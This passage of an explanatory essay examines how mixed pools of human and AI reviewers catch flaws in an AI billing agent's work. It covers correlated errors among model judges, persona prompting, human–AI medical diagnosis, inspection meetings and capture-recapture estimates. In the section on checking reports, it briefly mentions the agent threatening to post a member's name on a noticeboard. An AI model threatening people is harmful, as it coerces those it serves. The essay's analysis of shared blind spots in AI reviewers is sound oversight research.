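*Great Models Think Alike* sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

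Kim and colleagues found the same trend in separate data. They compared 71 models from one leaderboard on 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, where random choice would give 33%. The figure was higher for pairs of accurate models, even when the two came from different companies.

All these models are now old, but tests of newer ones gave similar results. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses and compared the choices with reference labels. On 400 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Five small models with downloadable weights were right 66% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20. Adjusting for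 how difficult each pair was for the small models hardly changed the result.

On a second dataset, about safety, the error correlations were 0.60 for the three leading models and 0.29 for the small ones. But the leading models were only slightly more accurate there, so accuracy can't be the whole explanation. Three Gemini models also had more correlated errors than the small models on the first dataset, but the difference was not clear on the second.

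Wrong labels could account for some of this. Suppose two judges each err independently on 4% of pairs, and 4% of the reference labels are wrong. Where a label is wrong, both judges will usually choose the better response, which will be scored as a shared error. That alone would produce a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues showed that flipping up to 10% of the labels made little difference for their small models, but those models make so many real errors that a few false ones hardly matter. Seeded flaws avoid the problem because the organiser knows each one is real.

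### What a panel of models is worth

If judges share mistakes, ten votes contain less information than ten independent votes would. Researchers express the loss as an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If ρ is 0, every judge counts in full, and if ρ is 1, the whole panel counts as one judge.

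*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to models that decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *SynthAVE* (2026) applied it to 21 model-prompt combinations that checked labels for online shopping.

| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
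| *SynthAVE*: 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Adding judges soon stops helping. With a correlation of 0.39, any number of similar models would be equivalent to at most 2.6 independent judges. Kohli's nine models were all wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On a second dataset, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 points. Voting can still help, since the panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its members.

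Kohli also calculated an effective number for human annotators on the first dataset and got 5.8, which suggests that people's errors are more varied. But the correct answer was whatever most of 100 annotators had chosen, so a mistake that most people share would have counted as correct. This makes human errors look less alike than they are.

The effective number doesn't measure how many flaws a pool of reviewers will find, because these panels vote, while in a pool one reviewer's report is enough. Suppose the figures for the three leading models also held for flaws, so that each model found 92% of them and the correlation between two models' misses was 0.56. A second model would then catch about 40% of the flaws that the first one missed, which is useful but far below the 92% that an independent second model would catch.

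Using models from different developers may add variety, but the evidence is mixed. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) reports that models from different families disagreed on 17.5% of legal questions and models from the same family on 11.4%, although two models can also disagree because one is worse. Among the leading models, Hossain and colleagues found nearly the same correlation between developers (0.42) as among the Gemini models (0.40).

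*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that two judges from different families, Gemma and Qwen, had the most similar errors of any two models tested. The study also replaced a single judge with a team in which some models proposed a verdict and another audited it. The gain was 10 percentage points where the team's errors were least similar to the judge's and 3 points where they were most similar. The teams whose errors differed most from the judge's paired a model that tended not to commit to a verdict with one that usually did. The study tested only six arrangements, so this pattern is tentative but worth testing further.

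Low correlation between reviewers' errors also helps little without skill, since even a coin toss makes errors uncorrelated with everyone else's. Hossain and colleagues added their five small models to six leading ones, which doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. On the first dataset, where the small models were much weaker, this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On the safety dataset, where all the models had similar accuracy, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3%. An organiser should set a minimum standard for AI reviewers for the same reason as for human ones.

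### Asking one model to act as several reviewers

An even cheaper option is to tell one model to review first as Abi and then as Tim. This helps only if the instruction changes which flaws the model catches.

Anderson and colleagues used GenderMag's styles to prompt a model in their 2025 study of software engineers, but they did so to adapt explanations of code to the reader. They gave Llama 3, released in 2024, one plain prompt and ten that each described a reader at one end of one of the five styles. Each of those ten included statements from the GenderMag survey that such a reader would agree or disagree with. The model explained three short programs in COBOL, an old programming language that none of the 53 engineers knew. Each engineer rated a plain explanation, one adapted to their own style and one adapted to the opposite style.

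Explanations that matched an engineer's style helped more often, but in some cases engineers found the opposite style just as helpful or more so. The engineers were rating explanations, and writing for a reader with a given style is a different task for the model from searching for errors in that style.

*SLMJury* (2026) comes closer, because it gave small models different personas and had them mark solutions as right or wrong. One Llama model began to accept wrong solutions with plausible reasoning when told to be lenient, and its score fell by 10.2%. Another small model second-guessed its own correct verdicts when told to be strict. The best judges hardly changed, and one varied by only 0.08% across six personas. Where personas did have an effect, they seem mainly to have changed how readily the models objected. If that is all they do, the strict reviewer catches every error the lenient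 one catches, so using both catches no more errors than using the strict one alone.

A more encouraging result comes from software testing. In *Towards Automated Crowdsourced Testing via Personified-LLM*, Yu, Ling and colleagues (2026) derived nine personas from 1,500 records of people testing apps. Each persona combines a mindset (methodical or jumping around), a strategy (such as concentrating on buttons or on text boxes) and a typing habit (such as entering long or invalid text). An AI agent with one of these personas then explored an app for 20 minutes at a time.

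The nine personas together triggered clearly more kinds of crash than nine runs of the same agent without a persona. They also found 11 functional bugs, meaning features that didn't work properly. Each persona found 3.4 of these on average, hardly more than the three found by the agent without a persona, so most of the gain came from different personas finding different bugs. For functional bugs, though, Yu and colleagues compared the nine personas with only one run of the agent without a persona, and nine runs might also have found more than three.

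The personas worked partly because they told the agent what to do. Three of them included typing long text, and with all three the agent found a bug in which long text covered the "Send" button. An agent exploring an app produces new evidence with every action, while a model reading a finished log has the same sixty steps whatever its persona. Yu and colleagues' result therefore supports letting AI reviewers run their own tests more than it supports giving them personalities.

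Giving AI reviewers different checks may be more useful than giving them different personas. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared 12 prompts, each about a different aspect of a proof's correctness, with the best single prompt repeated 12 times. The varied prompts gave more accurate and more consistent verdicts. Merging all 12 into one long prompt worked only about as well as the basic prompt, so running the checks separately mattered too. For the billing agent, one check could cover refunds, another dates and a third the files the agent opened.

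A model may also be unable to take on a person's way of thinking at all. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (2026) had models imitate particular scholars, and human raters judged at least 89% of the results to be either imitations of the scholar's past work or failed attempts at their thinking. *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) found that one category of personas made more varied errors than others but was less accurate, the same problem as with a coin toss.

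Geuenich, Joublin and Ceravola compared three AI agents playing GenderMag's personas with three human workshops. The agents and the people reviewed an interface with deliberate gender-related problems and found largely different barriers for users. Two human workshops might have differed as much, since human evaluators often disagree. But the agents found some barriers that the people missed, so a team could run the agents after its own walkthrough.

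### Combining people and models

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence that people and models make different mistakes. The study used 2,133 written medical cases and 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had entered on an online platform. Five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, ranked up to five possible diagnoses for each case. A program matched different names for the same disease and merged the lists, giving more weight to higher-ranked diagnoses and to more accurate sources.

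One physician paired with one model did better than either alone, although most of the models did better than the average physician. A group that included one of the two best models also did better than a group of the same size with only physicians.

| Who missed the diagnosis | How often | Who still listed it |
|---|---|---|
| A model | 34–54% of cases | A physician, in 30–38% of those cases |
| A model | 34–54% of cases | A group of five physicians, in 55–65% |
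| A physician | 49% of cases | A model, in 31–51% |

Physicians and models still shared some blind spots. A physician listed the right diagnosis in 51% of all cases but in at most 38% of those that a model had missed, so some cases were evidently hard for both. A mixed group has an advantage because two models shared even more blind spots. They agreed with each other more often than with physicians, particularly when both were wrong.

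The size of the benefit is specific to those models. A physician can add less to a newer model that misses fewer diagnoses, and the cases it still misses may be the ones physicians find hardest. The platform's editors also chose cases for their teaching value, so Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement as an upper limit for ordinary practice.

### Who should look first

These physicians never saw the models' lists. Zöller and colleagues leave it to later experiments to test whether seeing such a list would improve doctors' diagnoses, and they mention automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. The Greek teachers who stayed too close to a proposed grade had a similar problem, whether they thought the grade came from a colleague or an algorithm.

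Suppose an AI reviewer finds 80 of 100 flaws, and Karim, working separately, would find eight of the other 20. Together they would find 88. If he reads the model's report first and skips half of the parts it marked clean, he may find only four of those eight, for a total of 84. If he skips all of those parts, the total is 80, and he contributes only by removing false alarms. The report would still carry two reviewers' names, so a manager might trust it more than the model's report alone.

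Karim should therefore submit his findings before he sees the model's. He can then check its reports and look again at anything he overlooked. This takes more of his time than starting from the model's list. An organisation might save effort by calling in a second person only when Karim and the model disagree, as Zöller and colleagues suggest for diagnosis. This would settle many disputes, but nobody would take another look at the 12 flaws that both had missed.

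## Combining reports and testing for shared misses

Suppose Karim, Ingrid, Petra, a club member who has had a refund and an AI model each hand in a list of findings about the billing agent. A flaw on one of those lists does the club no good unless it reaches the person who repairs the code, and Karim's report about refunds may be the only one of its kind. The safest order of work is:

1. Everyone reviews alone and hands in a list before seeing anybody else's.
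2. The organiser merges the lists without dropping anything.
3. Two people match the duplicates and keep the original wording of every report.
4. Someone other than its author checks each distinct finding against the evidence.
5. The group discusses whatever the checks left open and decides what to repair first.

It is hard to tell when two reports describe the same flaw. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) analysed NASA inspection data in which one flaw could appear in several places and inspectors could describe it differently each time, so two people had to consolidate the lists. When Hornbæk and Frøkjær had evaluators match usability problems alone and then in teams, teamwork seemed to improve agreement and the evaluators preferred the result, but they still disagreed with outside experts.

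If the two matchers can't agree, they should keep the reports separate, which adds one check. Merging them wrongly can hide a flaw. Suppose someone files "wrong total in January" under Ingrid's month-end bug when the real cause was a refund. Fixing Ingrid's bug would then close both reports.

Checking a report is quick if it includes steps to reproduce the problem. For Karim's finding, the checker enters a £40 charge and a £40 refund and sees whether the balance is zero. If the problem doesn't reappear, the organiser should mark the report as unconfirmed and keep it, because an agent may behave differently on another run. The checker can also confirm that the agent threatened to put a member's name on the noticeboard, though people may still disagree about whether that is harmful.

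### What a meeting adds

Software teams traditionally met after reading a document, partly because they believed they would find flaws together that none of them had found alone. *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives* (McCarthy, Porter and colleagues, 1995) describes two studies at AT&T with conflicting results. Meetings contributed about 5% of the flaws found in 20 design inspections, but 33% in more than 100 code inspections.

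The higher figure may reflect how developers prepared more than how they worked as a team. Some developers had high gains whichever team they joined, and some said they used the time alone only to get to know the code and left the search for flaws until the meeting. Among the flaws found in meetings that the researchers could check against their notes, only 30% came up during or right after a group discussion, so a second look at the code may have been enough to find the rest.

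To test this, McCarthy and colleagues had 21 graduate students inspect requirements documents in teams of three. In some teams, members searched alone and then met. In others, they prepared alone and searched during the meeting. The rest skipped the meeting and searched alone twice. Teams that searched alone twice found 46% of the flaws, compared with 23% and 19% for the others. Those averages exaggerate the difference because the teams without a meeting mostly had the easier document.

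| Method | Easier document | Harder document |
|---|---|---|
| Search alone twice | 47% (4 teams) | 42% (1 team) |
| Search alone, then meet | 29% (1 team) | 23% (2 teams) |
| Prepare alone, then search in a meeting | 38% (1 team) | 15% (4 teams) |

Searching alone twice still did best on both documents, but half of these figures come from a single team. Johnson and Tjahjono (1998) report a larger and more convincing experiment, with 24 groups of three, in *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?* Reviews with a meeting took significantly more effort and did not find significantly more flaws, but they removed more false alarms, and participants preferred them. In *Assessing Software Review Meetings*, Porter and Johnson (1997) reanalysed two experiments they had run independently of each other and found many similarities between the results.

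Meetings can also drop flaws that individual reviewers found. Halling and Biffl (2002), in *Investigating the influence of software inspection process parameters on inspection meeting performance*, compared 31 teams' lists of flaws from before and after they met. The merged individual lists contained significantly more real flaws than the lists the teams agreed on, at every level of severity. The fewer people had found a flaw on their own, the more likely the team was to drop it in the meeting. A mixed pool of reviewers is meant to catch the flaws that few people find, so a badly run meeting can undo the benefit of mixing.

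*The Optimal Team Size for UML Design Inspections* (Boodoo, El Emam and colleagues, 2000) lists some likely reasons from research on groups that generate ideas: only one person can speak at a time, people hold back for fear of being judged, and some leave the work to others. A hesitant reviewer like Abi may be especially likely to drop a correct finding when colleagues question it, although none of these studies measured self-efficacy.

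A narrower agenda helps. *An Empirical Study on Groupware Support for Software Inspection Meetings* (Grünbacher, Halling and Biffl, 2003) reports that teams meeting on paper lost 32.2% of the real flaws they had found and gained 23.2%. In a later experiment, seven teams used software to rate each finding from 1 (no defect) to 5 (major defect), then discussed only the findings whose ratings diverged. They lost 2.7% of their real flaws on average, and their meetings took 100 minutes of effort instead of 293.

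The comparison isn't quite fair, because the paper-based teams also had to look for new flaws. The later teams removed only 15.5% of their false alarms, and the team that removed the most, 30.1%, lost 15.6% of its real flaws. People who sort findings by opinion have to accept more of one error to reduce the other, but a test with a £40 refund can show whether a finding is real.

In *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999) say the main goals of a meeting are to consolidate findings, remove false alarms and document the real flaws. If an organiser has already merged and checked the reports, the meeting can be short.

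### What voting does to a lone report

An organiser might accept only reports that several reviewers make, instead of checking every one. Suppose five people review the billing agent and make their mistakes independently. Three comprehensive reviewers each have a 0.1 probability of seeing the month-end error, and two selective reviewers each have a 0.4 probability. The chance that all five miss it is 0.9³ × 0.6², or 26%, so at least one of them will report it 74% of the time. Each reviewer also wrongly objects to 5% of sound items.

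| Reports needed | Flaw gets through to the organiser | False alarm on a sound item |
|---|---|---|
| One | 74% | 23% |
| Two | 30% | 2% |
| Three (a majority) | 6% | 0.1% |

Majority voting does so badly because only two people are good at finding this flaw. Even when both see it, they need a third vote from someone with a 10% chance of seeing it.

The one-report rule creates more work. If the agent produces 100 items and ten contain a flaw like this one, the organiser would have about 28 items to check, and seven of them would be flawed. At ten minutes each, the checks would take less than five hours. Majority voting would leave almost nothing to check, but it would miss more than nine of the ten flaws on average.

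The organiser should therefore check a flaw even if only one person reports it. One report doesn't prove that the flaw exists, but the lack of a second is very weak evidence against it when most of the pool would have missed it anyway. If there isn't time to check everything, the organiser should start with the flaws that could do the most damage. Starting with those that the most people reported would in effect bring back majority voting.

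### Designing a fair test of a mixed pool

Even in a large pool, reviewers can all miss the same flaws. Boodoo and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by Schneider and others in which nine teams of three students found an average of 35% of the flaws in a document and 78% between them. If all the flaws had been equally easy to find and the teams had missed them independently, together they would have found 98%. An organiser can run a trial to find out whether mixing styles would reduce the share of flaws that every team misses.

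The trial needs seeded flaws that resemble real ones. Briand and colleagues cite an argument by Musa and others that artificial flaws are much easier to find than real ones. The NASA inspections avoided this problem by reinserting flaws that developers had made or discovered later in the project into the documents. For the billing agent, the organiser could collect errors from its past jobs, with several omissions and several calculation errors at different points in the log.

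Before the trial, every reviewer fills in the style questionnaire and reviews a separate log so that the organiser can measure their ability. If the same log were used for both the ability scores and the trial result, a reviewer's good luck on that log would affect both.

The mixed and matched pools must have the same size and average ability, and they should also have similar combinations of strong and weak reviewers, because the spread of ability affects how many flaws a pool finds. If misses are independent, two reviewers who each find 50% of the flaws will together find 75%. One who finds 80% and one who finds 20% have the same average but will together find 84%.

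All the reviewers then work alone on the same log, with the same instructions and time limit. Because they don't confer, the organiser can use one round of reviews to assemble the findings of every possible pool. The main result is the share of seeded flaws that everyone in a pool missed, averaged separately for mixed and matched pools. The matched pools should include both all-comprehensive and all-selective ones. The organiser should also count false alarms, because a mixed pool could find more flaws just by objecting to more things.

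### Counting people instead of pools

Twenty-four reviewers can form 10,626 pools of four, but the sample size is still the number of people, as with the 19 inspectors in the 2015 study. Briand and colleagues faced a similar problem when they simulated hundreds of inspections by recombining the same inspectors. Inspections that share people give similar results, so they sensibly treated the eight documents as their sample when they tested for differences.

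The shuffling test suggested for the 2015 study also gives a fair comparison here. The organiser keeps each person's findings fixed, randomly reassigns the style labels among reviewers of similar ability, and recalculates how much lower the share of shared misses is in the mixed pools than in the matched ones. If fewer than 5% of several thousand shuffles produce a gap as large as the real one, luck is an unlikely explanation. The comparison accounts for an excellent reviewer belonging to many pools, because this is true in every shuffle.

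The test also shows when a trial is too small. Six reviewers, three of each style, form 15 pairs but can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways. Even if the real division by style produced the largest gap of the ten, this would happen by chance one time in ten.

Regnell and colleagues published a full grid of who found what in their experiment on reading as a tester, designer or user, so anyone can see whether mixing those roles helped. Fifteen students read the document about a parking garage, five in each role. The 125 possible trios with one person in each role found 14.3 of the 30 flaws on average. The 30 possible trios whose members all had the same role also found 14.3. The trios looked diverse on paper, but mixing the roles gained almost nothing. (The grid for the cash machine document is less reliable. It credits one student with no flaws, while another table in the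 paper credits the same student with 13.)

The experiment could still have missed a useful difference. In Regnell and colleagues' simulation, the statistical test consistently picked up differences in detection probability of more than 0.3, such as 0.45 for one role and 0.1 for another. But the simulation used ten readers per role for each document, and the real experiment had only five. Differences between cognitive styles may well be smaller than 0.3, so an organiser with a dozen reviewers can rule out a very large benefit from mixing styles but not a modest one.

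### Estimating the flaws that nobody reported

In ordinary work, nobody knows how many flaws there are. Biologists have the same problem counting animals, and solve it by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many of them turn up in the next catch. In a review, a flaw that two people find counts as a recapture.

Suppose Karim finds 20 flaws and Ingrid finds 15, with 10 in common. Karim found two thirds of Ingrid's flaws, so if he also found two thirds of all the flaws, there must be 30. In general,

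estimated total = (Karim's flaws × Ingrid's flaws) / flaws in common

El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, derive this from a table with one unknown cell.

| | Ingrid found | Ingrid missed |
|---|---|---|
| Karim found | 10 | 10 |
| Karim missed | 5 | ? |

Ingrid found half of the flaws that Karim found. If their misses are independent, she should also have found half of those he missed. She found five that he missed, so there should be another five that neither found.

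If they had only three flaws in common, the estimate would be 100, with 68 still unseen. Such a small overlap makes the estimate sensitive to mistakes in matching duplicates, since one more match would lower it to 75 and one fewer would raise it to 150. Chapman's correction adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, which gives 83 here and still works if there is no overlap.

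El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated 48 combinations of easy and hard flaws with strong and weak inspectors. Chapman's version of the estimate was the best for deciding whether two inspectors' work needed another review, a decision that doesn't require an exact estimate. In one of their examples, inspectors find 20 of 30 flaws and the organisation requires them to find at least 57%. An estimate of 24 flaws is too low, but the document passes either way.

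The independence assumption is a bigger problem, especially for a mixed pool. Return to the reviewers of types X and Y, who each find 25% of flaws but have opposite strengths, and suppose there are 100 flaws, 50 of each kind. On average, the results would be roughly these:

| Pair | Flaws in common | Estimated total | Flaws the pair finds | Share it seems to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and X | 8.5 | 74 | 41.5 | 56% |
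| X and Y | 4 | 156 | 46 | 29% |

Two Xs miss the same hard flaws, which appear in neither list, so the estimated total is too low. An X and a Y look for different things, so their lists overlap less and the formula estimates that many flaws remain. An organiser who used these estimates to choose between the pairs would pick the worse one. If two copies of an AI model reported the same 20 flaws, the estimated total would be exactly 20, which implies that no others remain.

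In practice, the estimates are usually too low. Briand and colleagues found this in the NASA data and concluded that no method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, 1995) also attributes underestimates to assumptions that software reviews don't fully meet.

For larger pools, Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife, which allows for some flaws being harder to find than others. In its simplest form, it estimates the total number of flaws by multiplying the number that only one reviewer found by (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of reviewers, and adding the result to the number of distinct flaws found. A 2004 review by Thelin and colleagues of research on these estimates found that most evaluations also recommended the jackknife, but that practical experience was lacking.

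The parking garage data show that the jackknife can still underestimate the number of flaws. The 15 students found 24 flaws, three of them by only one student each, so the simple version estimates a total of 26.8. The document contained 30. A low estimate is therefore a poor reason to stop reviewing. A high estimate does justify looking further, although it may be a false alarm when the reviewers have complementary styles.

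### When a pool is diverse only on paper

Most of the warning signs appear in records that an organiser will already have:

- The pool has equal numbers of Abi-like and Tim-like labels, but the full scores are close together.
- Reviewers open the same steps and run the same tests whatever their scores.
- Comprehensive and selective reviewers share as many findings with each other as with people of their own style.
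- Most of the findings that come from only one style turn out to be false alarms.
- Mixed pools do no better than pools with shuffled labels.
- Everyone read the AI model's list before writing their own.
- No confirmed finding from a single reviewer ever reaches the final report.

A diagram of which group found which flaws is less informative than it looks because it depends on the number of readers. Regnell and colleagues point out that a single reader can move a flaw from "found only by testers" to "found by testers and users". With enough readers, every group will find nearly everything, while with very few, chance differences will make the groups seem to specialise. It is more useful to compare how often each group finds each flaw, and to repeat the comparison on a new log before using it to decide whom to hire.
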